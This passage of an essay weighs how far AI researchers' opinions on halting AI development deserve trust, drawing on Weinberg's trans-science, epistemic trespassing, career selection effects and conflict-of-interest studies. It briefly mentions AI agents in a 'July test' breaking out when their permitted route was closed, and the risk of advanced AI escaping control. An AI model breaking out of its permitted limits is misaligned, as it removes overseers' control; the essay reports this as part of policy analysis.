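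Another example is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers combined the failure rates of individual parts and arrived at figures such as 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. To check that figure, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and would expect to see one accident. Also, no one could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail.

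Nobody can estimate the chance that advanced AI will escape human control by running the experiment thousands of times, and nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong. Engineers estimating the risk of a reactor accident could at least test the reactor's parts, but the AI system in question does not exist yet. AI researchers know more than anyone about the existing systems from which such an estimate has to start, but a researcher who puts the danger at 10% is still giving an opinion.

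A single problem can involve both fact and opinion. Weinberg writes that physicists knew a boiling-water reactor would suffer a catastrophe if all its safety rods failed just as the turbine tripped, unless engineers had taken further precautions. They disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together. AI researchers are in much the same position. They could show that agents in the July test broke out when the permitted route was closed, but they cannot show how likely a far more capable system is to do something similar with permanent consequences.

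A letter in reply to Weinberg, also called *Science and Trans-Science*, separates questions that science can never answer from those that it cannot answer yet. A moratorium would give researchers more time, which helps only with questions they will eventually be able to answer. They will probably be able to find out which training runs led to the July attack, but probably not the exact probability of extinction.

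Weinberg saw that reducing the danger could also make the dispute irrelevant. Experts argued over how much radiation reactors could safely release until engineers learned to build reactors that released at most a hundredth of the permitted amount. Alignment researchers might one day end the argument over AI in the same way, without anyone having calculated the original risk.

Even an exact probability would not settle whether to halt. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that how much evidence people should demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should want better evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

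The same reasoning applies to a new AI system. Suppose there is a chance *p* that the system is unsafe. If developers go ahead and it is unsafe, the loss is *L*. If they stop and it was safe, the loss is *C*. Going ahead has an expected loss of *pL*, and stopping has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is better to go ahead only if:

*p* < *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a disaster would be 9 times as bad as a needless halt, the highest acceptable risk is 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the highest acceptable risk is 1%. Two people who agree that the risk is 5% can therefore disagree about whether to halt, and no experiment will show which is right. A researcher who calls a model "safe enough" has chosen a highest acceptable risk, perhaps without noticing.

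### Who knows about what

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines an expert as someone who has enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret it. Experts trespass when they pass judgement in a field where they lack one or the other. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Trespassing is harder to avoid when a question spans several fields. Geologists, palaeontologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, and each group needs evidence from the others. Deciding whether to halt AI research requires an even wider range of knowledge.

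| Question | Who knows most about it | What AI researchers can add |
|---|---|---|
| Would present methods keep much more capable AI aligned? | Researchers who study alignment in frontier models | Nearly all the evidence, though only from weaker systems |
| Could people recover from a failure? | Security specialists and people who run power grids, hospitals and networks | What the AI might be able to do |
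| Are capabilities outrunning alignment? | AI researchers and outside evaluators | Most of the measurements |
| Would researchers use the extra time well? | Alignment researchers, and people who fund or manage research | The experiments they would run |
| Would a cheaper course work? | Regulators, lawyers and AI researchers together | Which safeguards are technically possible |
| What would delay cost? | Economists, doctors and demographers | Guesses about what better AI could do |
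| Could inspectors catch a cheat? | Chip engineers, arms inspectors and intelligence agencies | How much computation a dangerous model needs |
| Would rival governments keep their word? | Diplomats and specialists on each country | Very little |
| How likely is extinction? | Nobody | Informed opinion |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Nobody has special authority | The same say as other citizens |

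"AI researchers" is too broad a label for the first row. Collins and Evans (2002) write in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that often only about a dozen people are deeply involved in a scientific controversy. They would count all other scientists, outside their own specialisms, as members of the public. They would also count as experts some people without any qualifications who have special experience relevant to the question.

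A physicist who reviewed the pair's ideas for Physics World thought this undervalued scientists in neighbouring fields. He would rather have a physicist from another branch referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who had only learned to talk like the specialists. He seems right. By the same reasoning, a computer-vision researcher, who knows how training can go wrong, can probably judge questions about alignment better than most people, but that knowledge doesn't help predict what the Chinese government will do.

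Collins and Evans also note that scientists just outside a controversy tend to be more certain of the answer than those inside it, because they hear a simplified version of the dispute. A general poll of AI researchers is therefore likely to include some who are more confident than the specialists, in either direction.

Rivalry between countries, for example, is outside AI researchers' field. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems. The researchers gave competition between the United States and China 1.77, well below every other problem. The American public had given it 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the wording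 lowered the researchers' score, since some may have thought the risk was real but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. In any case, training in machine learning is no reason to prefer the researchers' rating to the public's.

The best length for a halt can depend heavily on questions outside AI research. In the earlier calculation, it rose from 7 years to 30 when the assumed harm from a year's delay fell to a tenth. A researcher who knew both the danger and the pace of alignment research exactly would still not know which length was right, because the harm from delay depends on medicine, economics, and how much future generations count.

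However, partial expertise can settle the whole question if the technical answer is extreme enough. If AI researchers could show that no AI system would ever escape control, the main alignment argument for a halt would fail, whatever diplomats and economists thought. If they could instead show that the next model would certainly kill everyone, hardly anyone would ask about the downsides of a delay. AI researchers can't show either of these things, which is why step (b) has force.

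### An economist judges an AI researcher

When Hinton began warning about AI in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen replied, in a column that ran in the Star Tribune, that AI experts are not the real experts on AI's broader effects. He thought the United States had made this mistake during the pandemic by relying on public health officials who put safety above everything else. He quoted one of them, Anthony Fauci, as saying "I'm not an economist." Hinton's remarks about unemployment made Cowen trust his judgement less, because labour-saving technology has long been a major source of material progress. Cowen also counted Hinton among those calling for a pause, although Hinton thought at the time that development should continue.

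Cowen follows steps (a) and (b) here, but uses them to discount a warning. He is right that Hinton's knowledge of neural networks does not make Hinton an authority on employment. Cowen also complained that he was hearing no systematic analysis of the costs and benefits of AI progress. Bostrom, Gan and others have since published such analyses, but their answers vary so much with their assumptions that economic expertise has not settled the question either.

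Cowen concedes that the debate is largely about prior beliefs. His own are that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that national rivalries will always exist and that intellectuals too easily talk themselves into expecting doom. These beliefs lead him to favour AI progress, and Hinton's weakness in economics does not support any of them. Cowen also says that even very impressive AI will probably lack the skills to destroy or enslave people, but that is a judgement about AI capabilities, on which Hinton, not Cowen, is the expert.

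So nobody who gives an opinion on the whole decision is an expert on all of it, whether they are a researcher, an economist, a campaigner or a company head. Ballantyne concludes more generally that people should be far less confident about questions of this kind. He thinks they can still look into such questions, but should not hold confident opinions without the knowledge to support them.

### Objections to the argument

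Many researchers would reply that outsiders understand too little to judge their field. Polanyi warned that cranks would swamp scientific journals if experts did not keep them out. Weinberg saw that public debate could make a remote accident seem likely, and that American engineers had added one safety system after another as a result, but he thought the public had helped to make the reactors safer. Soviet citizens had no such right to take part, and until shortly before he wrote, Soviet pressurised-water reactors had no containment shells, because their engineers insisted that the accidents the shells were for could not happen. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was of a different Soviet type, and it had no full containment shell. American citizens did not understand reactors better than Soviet engineers did, but they were less willing to take an expert's word that an accident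 was impossible.

Experts also decide among themselves who counts as an expert, as the economist Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply to Ballantyne. A group can claim a subject as its own without really understanding it, which Smith calls "epistemic squatting". He recalls that the writer Zeynep Tufekci was right about masks early in the pandemic when the health agencies were wrong, though he admits that other outsiders spread dangerous nonsense. He notes that it is fairly easy to tell experts from cranks in chemistry, because experts can make useful things happen and show others how to repeat them. AI researchers pass this test when they build models, but nobody, including the researchers who want a halt, has passed it for predicting how superintelligence would behave.

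The objection is therefore right that outsiders have to learn the technical facts from people who know them. Ballantyne recounts, for example, that when scientists announced that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Alfred Mele learned enough of their science to assess the claim. Outsiders who do the same with AI have no reason to defer to researchers on the rest of the decision.

The argument limits the questions on which experts deserve deference but leaves their expertise intact, so it does not discredit every profession. Doctors, too, believed in medicine before they joined it and earn their living from it, yet nobody thinks their approval of medicine worthless. A surgeon knows the chance that an operation will fail, but the patient decides whether to have it. Courts draw a similar line. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses must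 keep to their own field, and that they may not leave it merely by saying they are no longer speaking as experts.

Weinberg also limited where his criteria applied. He was happy for the public to support science that failed every external test, as long as it was good and cheap, and he raised the question of which science to support only when the science made serious demands on society. Frontier AI and medicine both make such demands. Patients can see that treatments work, so they do not have to rely on doctors' opinion of their own profession, but nobody can yet see whether superintelligence would be worth its risks.

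The third objection is that having a motive for making a claim does not make the claim false. This is correct, and it limits what steps (c) and (d) can show. Weinberg's passion for nuclear energy had no effect on how much uranium was in the ground, which geologists could check. His forecast that the new reactors were 10 to 15 years away was much harder to check, so readers had to rely on his judgement, and his enthusiasm was a good reason to be cautious about it.

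AI researchers' claims divide in the same way. Their motives hardly matter when they publish a proof, measurement or argument that others can examine, but both their knowledge and their motives matter a great deal when they ask the public to trust their judgement. Companies make the public rely more on trust when they keep evidence private, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment.

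### A reason to discount

How much researchers' approval should change someone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely they are to approve if continuing is wise as they are if it is unwise. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that continuing is wise. If a typical researcher would have a 90% chance of approving if continuing were wise and a 30% chance if it were unwise, the ratio is 3, and hearing the approval should raise the 50% to 75%. Now suppose the researcher knows little about diplomacy or economics and likes the work, and so would have a 75% chance of approving even if continuing were unwise. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the approval should raise the 50% only to about 55%.

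These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the limit of the sceptics' argument. It can lower the ratio towards 1, where approval is no evidence either way. Approval would be a reason for a halt only if the ratio fell below 1, meaning that researchers were *more* likely to approve when continuing was unwise than when it was wise. Nothing in steps (a) to (d) suggests this. Someone who distrusts the researchers completely is left with the 50% they started with, and has to look at the arguments directly.

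Researchers' limited knowledge weakens their warnings as much as their approval, at least when the warnings concern the whole decision. Only steps (c) and (d) could justify treating warnings and approval differently. A researcher who calls for a halt goes against the belief that probably drew them into the field, and against the income the field provides.

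## How the choice of career filters expert opinion

Step (c) in the sceptics' argument, that people who believe in a field are more likely to join it, does not depend on anyone being dishonest. Suppose 100 able students consider a career in AI, and each weighs the evidence as fairly as possible. Those who conclude that more capable AI would do more harm than good will mostly choose other careers. Ten years later, a journalist who asks AI researchers whether their work should continue will hear mostly from those who disagreed. Their answers may all be honest and well informed, but because of this selection effect, they don't represent the views of the original 100.

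### Why rational experts can still be a skewed sample

An online essay, *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, sums up the problem: "The best-informed opinions tend to be the most selection-biased ones." People who can't follow the mathematics of string theory, a speculative theory of what matter is made of, would naturally ask string theorists whether it is true. But few people would become string theorists without believing in it first. The essay argues that experts would be a skewed sample even if they were all perfectly rational and started with the same beliefs and values, as long as three conditions held:

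- Experts come across different evidence.
- They choose a field according to how valuable it would be to learn more about it.
- Learning more about the field seems more valuable to people who accept its premises.

People who happen to hear the better arguments for string theory will go on to study it, while people who happen to hear the better arguments against it will study something else. The first and third conditions probably hold for AI. The second is only partly true, because people also choose careers for pay or enjoyment.

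As a result, a field's supporters usually know more of its technical detail than its critics do. The essay's author does not believe in homeopathy, but expects a homeopath to sound more technically literate in a public debate. Outsiders cannot observe expertise directly, so they judge it by signs such as citations, confidence and a professional manner. Researchers have a reason to improve these signs as well as their knowledge, so the most impressive expert probably knows a lot but probably also looks more expert than they are.

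A reader objected in the comments that rational experts could not go on disagreeing. Under Aumann's agreement theorem, two rational people who start from the same beliefs must hold the same opinions if their current opinions are common knowledge between them. It would then not matter who happened to see which evidence. The author replied that, for this to happen, researchers would have to tell one another everything they believe faster than they form new beliefs. The reply is convincing, since people who decide against a career in AI seldom write to AI researchers to explain why.

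Another reader thought string theory was a bad example, because physicists reliably agree once they have good evidence. That is a fair point about questions that experiments can settle, but experiments can't yet settle whether building superintelligence would turn out well.

A third comment raised the problem of which experts to ask. String theorists, theoretical physicists and physicists in general would probably give different answers, so anyone can pick the group whose answer they like. The commenter suggested looking at how strongly people's views on the question influence who joins each group. By this rule, chip engineers should be a fairly unbiased source on whether inspectors could find a hidden data center, since hardly anyone becomes a chip engineer because of their views about treaties.

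### A worked example

Suppose the true value of a field to the world is *v*, which is positive if the world is better off with the field and negative if it is worse off. Many people consider joining. Their estimates of *v* are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall within 1 of the truth. Everyone whose estimate is above 0.5 joins. The share who join is:

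1 − Φ(0.5 − *v*)

The average estimate among those who join is:

*v* + φ(0.5 − *v*) / [1 − Φ(0.5 − *v*)]

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point.

Now suppose that after some years every member makes a second, independent estimate that is as good as the first. Each member averages their two estimates and leaves if the result is below 0.5.

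| True value of the field | Share who join | Members' average estimate on joining | Share of members who later leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 69% | 1.51 | 10% |
| 0 | 31% | 1.14 | 46% |
| −1 | 7% | 0.94 | 84% |

Between the top row and the bottom row, a field's true value falls by 2, but its members' average estimate falls by only about 0.6. The few people who join the harmful field think it does almost as much good as the valuable field really does. Every member of every field has an estimate above 0.5, so a member's approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of the field's value. Someone who knew the size of the errors and the threshold for joining could calculate the true value of −1 from the average estimate of 0.94, but nobody knows these numbers for a real field.

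People's decisions to join or leave are much better evidence. In the example, someone who considers joining the valuable field is about ten times as likely to do so as someone who considers joining the harmful one. To use this, an outsider would need to know how many people considered the field and turned it down, which hardly anyone records. Departures are easier to count, and the harmful field loses more than eight times as large a share of its members as the valuable one. Asking the members who stay would not reveal this difference, because they all still think the field is worth more than 0.5.

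The result depends heavily on the example's assumption that everyone chooses a career by its value to the world. Suppose instead that one person in twenty joins regardless of their estimate, for the salary or because the puzzles are fun. The members' average estimate on joining is then 1.47 in the valuable field and 0.08 in the harmful one. Opinion in the field now follows the truth fairly well, because so few others join the harmful field that those who join regardless make up 44% of it. This works only if people who joined for the money are candid about what they think. The selection effect could be severe or mild in a real field, and only evidence about that field can show which.

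### Philosophers of religion

The essay's main evidence is that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards belief in God, compared with 16% of everyone who answered the PhilPapers survey of philosophers. *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion* (Kraay, 2013) gives matching figures of 70 out of 101 philosophers of religion and 295 out of 1,803 philosophers with doctorates. The gap was just as wide in the 2020 survey, where, among those who chose a side, 78% of specialists and 17% of other philosophers were theists. But this was by far the largest difference between specialists and non-specialists on any subject in the survey, so the essay's example is extreme.

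The gap could also exist because the specialists know more, and the same survey result fits both explanations. The blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) argued that philosophers of religion have studied the arguments in depth, and that other philosophers are therefore more confident in atheism than they should be. It cited Quentin Smith, an atheist philosopher who thought that most of his fellow non-believers had no good justification for their view.

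In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked 139 philosophers of religion how they came to the field and whether their beliefs had changed. About 44% said that their religious upbringing or identity had drawn them to it. But one atheist had specialised in the field partly because she thought its work was weaker than work in metaphysics, so there were more obvious things left to say.

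Seventeen of the respondents had gone from belief to non-belief and 13 had gone the other way, but more had started as believers, so these counts alone don't show that studying the arguments weakens belief. Of the 85 current theists, 11 had once been atheists or agnostics. Of the 33 current atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been believers. If nobody else in these two groups had changed sides, 86 of them started as believers and 12 of those (14%) lost their belief, while 32 started as non-believers and 11 of those (34%) gained it.

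The same figures show that the group had 86 believers at the start and has 85 now. The changes of mind almost cancelled out, so they cannot explain why the field has so many theists. This is good evidence for selection, but some people changed their minds as undergraduates, before they had specialised, and the survey would have missed anyone who lost their faith and left the field.

Knowledge may still play some part. In an earlier survey, De Cruz asked philosophers to rate arguments about God's existence. They rated arguments for their own side more highly, which she at first attributed to confirmation bias. After analysing the individual arguments more closely, she concluded that specialising in the field also made a difference, according to First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012).

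De Cruz does not think that self-selection alone gives a philosopher a reason to revise their views, and this seems right. An AI researcher's reasons for approving of AI are no worse because colleagues joined for the same reasons. But those colleagues' agreement adds little support, since people who disagreed would probably not be in the field. De Cruz warns that specialists surrounded by like-minded people can come to believe in a consensus that does not exist outside their field.

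### Selection among AI researchers and AI safety researchers

In an early attempt to measure this effect in AI, AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compared different groups' predictions of when AI would reach human level. The typical researcher working on artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the typical AI researcher outside that area. AI Impacts suggested that optimists were more likely to enter the field, and that published predictions were probably decades too early. It also acknowledged that the optimists might simply have known more. AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected, which supports this caveat more than the estimate.

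The choice of career also affects who warns about AI. People who think the danger is negligible have little reason to work on reducing it, so AI safety researchers will tend to rate the risk higher than equally well-informed people who considered the question and chose other work. This gives sceptics a reason to think that some experts overestimate the risk, but that reason applies much less to researchers who joined the field to build more capable systems and became worried later.

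Safety researchers at AI companies pass through a second filter. Someone who thinks that nobody should build frontier models is unlikely to work for a company that builds them, and may instead join a group that campaigns for a halt, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most of those who do join a company believe that the danger is serious and that they can reduce it from inside. If a poll found that company safety staff favoured continuing with care while the institute's staff favoured stopping, the difference would mainly reflect who had chosen to work at each place.

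### A tournament between specialists and forecasters

If selection makes specialists too worried, capable outsiders should be less worried than the specialists. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, compared the two groups. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants made forecasts, explained them and discussed them in teams. They could earn money by persuading others and by correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, since nobody could check a forecast about the year 2100 in time to reward its accuracy.

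The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups differed most over AI. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Part of this gap may come from how the specialists were recruited. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long encouraged people to work on AI risk. The specialists also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the specialists who took part were unusually open to strange ideas, because most specialists would find taking part an odd way to spend several months. The superforecasters were not a neutral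 group either, because a forecaster who came to think that AI was likely to kill everyone might well have left forecasting to work on AI safety.

Estimates of such small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public to give the probability of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. The format probably affects specialists and superforecasters less, but the institute had not tested them in the same way.

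Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, despite their discussion, neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. They argue that this is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought than if they were weighing clues methodically. People who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were, as one would expect if they spent most of their time with people who agreed with them.

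By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the specialists and superforecasters had been almost equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The specialists did better on four tests of AI progress, where they had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. One of these outcomes was that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which the specialists had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

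On climate technology, the specialists did worse.

| Outcome in 2024 | Specialists' median forecast | Superforecasters' median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. A selection effect would produce this pattern, because people who choose to work on a technology will expect a lot from it whether or not it succeeds. Two fields are too few to prove a selection effect, but the results are a reason not to conclude from the AI forecasts alone that AI specialists are better forecasters in general.

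The scores also do not show who was right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Participants who were better at predicting one another's answers gave lower risk estimates, but this is weak evidence that the risks are low, because people whose own answers are typical can more easily guess the typical answer.

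### Telling selection from knowledge

AI Impacts suggests a useful standard for comparison, namely what random people would predict if they became well informed. Nobody can give randomly chosen people a decade's experience of training frontier models, but there are partial substitutes.

One way to test whether career choice filters opinion is to survey students before they choose a speciality and again years later, including those who chose something else. If the future AI researchers were already more enthusiastic about AI than their classmates, that difference came from selection. If they became more enthusiastic during their training, they may have learned something, but they may also have picked up their colleagues' opinions. To tell these apart, the survey would have to ask which evidence changed their minds, and someone outside the field would have to examine that evidence.

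People who change sides, as Hinton did, have an insider's knowledge without the belief that drew them in. A safety researcher who came to think the danger was small would be just as informative. But famous converts are a poor guide to the overall balance, because the news covers scientists who become alarmed and misses those who quietly stop worrying. De Cruz's figures show that a fair count must include changes in both directions and compare each with the number of people who started on that side. It must also include people who have left the field, whom surveys of current researchers miss.

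Well-informed outsiders are a third source. A biologist or mathematician who took up AI as a tool may know a lot about what it can do without having staked a career on building it being wise. If such people agree with AI researchers, selection is a less likely explanation for the researchers' view, but disagreement is harder to interpret because outsiders may be free of the insiders' bias or may just know less. The superforecasters had months to argue with the same specialists and still underestimated AI progress by more than the specialists did.

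## How conflicts of interest affect expert testimony

Step (d) in the sceptics' argument is that researchers gain if their field continues. People have a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose by the answer to a question they are judging. Outsiders will find it hard to tell bias from a conflict of interest apart from a selection effect. An AI company's staff may be optimistic because their jobs made them so, or because optimists applied for the jobs.

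### What AI researchers stand to gain

Money is the easiest interest to measure. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and its competitors offer top engineers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the industry's pay comes as shares. CNBC reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI employees had sold $6.6 billion worth in a single sale that valued the company at $500 billion. In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. A halt might let Anthropic keep selling its current models, but would probably remove much of the growth that investors are paying for.

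Suppose a researcher owns $3 million of shares, and a halt would halve their value but lower the researcher's own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. If they value their life at $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, the extra safety is worth $100,000 to them and the halt costs them $1.5 million. They would come out ahead only if the halt cut their risk of death by more than 15 percentage points. A neighbour with no shares gets the same safety without that loss, so the two could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether they want a halt. This calculation leaves out concern for other people, which many researchers have.

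Professors have a milder version of this interest. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) found that large technology companies had funded more than half of the computer scientists whose funding could be traced at four leading universities. That count predates ChatGPT. Academics now also need the companies for access to frontier models, because training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

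Experts can also have non-financial interests. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) include power and status among these in *The Limits of Transparency*. A halt would reduce the value of specialised skills that AI researchers spent years developing, and a researcher who called for one might have to tell friends at work that their project was a mistake.

Experts' attraction to the work itself can also affect their testimony. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, described this attraction in April 1954 at his security clearance hearing (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised the US government against developing the hydrogen bomb. By early 1951 Edward Teller and others had much better ideas for building one, and the committee never raised its moral objections again. Oppenheimer's explanation was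 that people who see something "technically sweet" build it first and argue about its use only once it works.

Oppenheimer gave another reason at the same hearing, saying that if the committee had had the technical knowledge it gained later, it would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon from the Soviet Union. So the new ideas changed the strategic argument as well as making the work more attractive. He was also defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the bomb, which gave him a motive to play down his earlier opposition.

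In 2015, eight years before he left Google, Geoffrey Hinton expected governments to misuse AI. When Nick Bostrom asked why he kept working on it, Hinton cited the appeal of discovery (Khatchadourian, 2015, *The Doomsday Invention*). A researcher's decision to stay in the field is therefore poor evidence that the researcher thinks it safe.

### How an interest changes an honest opinion

Experimenters can separate the effect of an interest from a selection effect by assigning people to sides. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages of evidence about a road accident and randomly assigned each to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit. Before the two sides bargained, each student guessed what a judge had awarded on the same evidence, and earned a reward if the guess was close. The judge had awarded $30,560,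 and plaintiffs guessed about $21,800 more than defendants on average.

Some of the pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only about $4,700, and 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

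A reward for accuracy did not make the students neutral, even though they had been on their side for only one exercise. AI researchers spend years on their side, but nobody has told them to win a lawsuit, and their job includes looking for faults in arguments. Litigants at least learn from a judge's ruling when they guessed wrong, while nothing comparable corrects an opinion about whether superintelligence will turn out well.

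Professional training reduces the problem less than one might hope. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked 139 auditors from a large accounting firm to judge five sets of accounts that the rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company itself had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved 29% of the accounts and the second 21%, even though no money depended on their answers and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have put them on guard.

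The eight-point gap is modest. Both groups rejected most of the accounts, which the experimenters had designed to stretch the rules. The auditors' own valuations also favoured whoever had hired them, but that difference could have been due to chance. If these results are a fair guide, a conflict of interest mostly changes judgments in doubtful cases, and whether a new model is "safe enough" is usually a doubtful case.

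In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues tested whether people believe their own biased statements. Volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company and gave a public opinion of its value. They then gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned $3 extra if it was close to the estimate of a panel of finance and accounting professors. The private valuations were biased too. The agents were apparently not hiding a more accurate opinion, so an appeal to their honesty would not have helped.

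A conflict of interest can also affect which evidence gets produced. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through the company's papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. A former OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Such a system can give the public a rosy picture even if every published sentence is true. However, this testimony is anonymous and concerns a single company, and OpenAI did let outsiders investigate and report on the July attack, which was unflattering to the company.

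### Tobacco and drug research

The most extreme measurement comes from research on passive smoking. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero's *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998) examined 106 reviews of the evidence. Of the 31 reviews written by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The reviews' quality, topic, date and peer-review status did not explain the gap.

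Passive smoking is harmful, so these figures show how often each group called a harmful thing harmless. They also limit how much a reassuring review should have changed a reader's belief. Even if industry-linked authors always called harmless things harmless, their reassurance would have a likelihood ratio of only 31 ÷ 29, or about 1.07, which would raise a 50% belief that passive smoking was harmless to 52%. Reassurance from the other authors could have raised it to 88%.

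A reader weighing expert testimony doesn't need to know whether the industry changed the experts' minds or chose experts who already agreed with it. Either way, the reader could have predicted the conclusion from the experts' ties. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because ending the payments would change only the opinions that the payments had produced.

The pattern continues in research on e-cigarettes. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications, in which 95.1% of the studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those the tobacco industry funded.

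In medicine the effect is smaller, and researchers have measured it far more thoroughly. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combines 75 papers that compared trials funded by drug and device makers with other trials. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to draw favourable overall conclusions.

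Standard checks for bad methods did not explain the difference between industry-sponsored studies and others. Industry studies did as well on most of the checks and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But a trial can pass these checks and still favor a company's drug by comparing it with too small a dose of a rival. Cochrane also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often, so part of the bias came from how the results were interpreted.

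*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the most cited trials funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those funded partly by industry. Bias may not explain all of this gap, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, and public funders may be more willing to pay for trials whose results could go against the manufacturer.

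The gap between 94% and 13% in the passive-smoking reviews is far wider than any in the drug trials. One likely reason is that a trial counts the patients who recovered or died, whereas a reviewer has to weigh dozens of conflicting studies. The tobacco companies were also defending their main product. An opinion about whether to halt AI research resembles the reviews in both ways, since it rests on judgement and a halt would threaten the industry's main business.

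Tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product killed people, whereas the heads of several AI companies have signed a statement that theirs might cause human extinction. An AI company's interest therefore predicts its researchers' answers much less reliably, and the 94% figure doesn't apply to them. The drug studies are probably a better guide to what AI companies publish about particular models. As with those studies, it makes sense to read the measurements before the conclusions and to ask which tests the company chose not to run.

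### When experts declare their interests

The usual remedy is disclosure, where experts say who pays them and listeners adjust. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes a test of this that Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran and published in 2005. Of 147 students, some estimated the value of jars of coins after seeing them briefly from about three feet away. The others could examine the jars closely and advised the estimators. Estimators earned more for accuracy. Advisers did too in one version, but in the other versions they earned more if the estimate was too high. The average jar held $18.16.

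| Advisers' pay | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of error | Estimator's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards accuracy, and estimators know | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| Rewards high estimates, and estimators do not know | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| Rewards high estimates, and estimators know | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse because advisers exaggerated more. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their guesses varied more. The average estimate in the last row is almost exactly right only by luck. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought their guesses closer to the true value.

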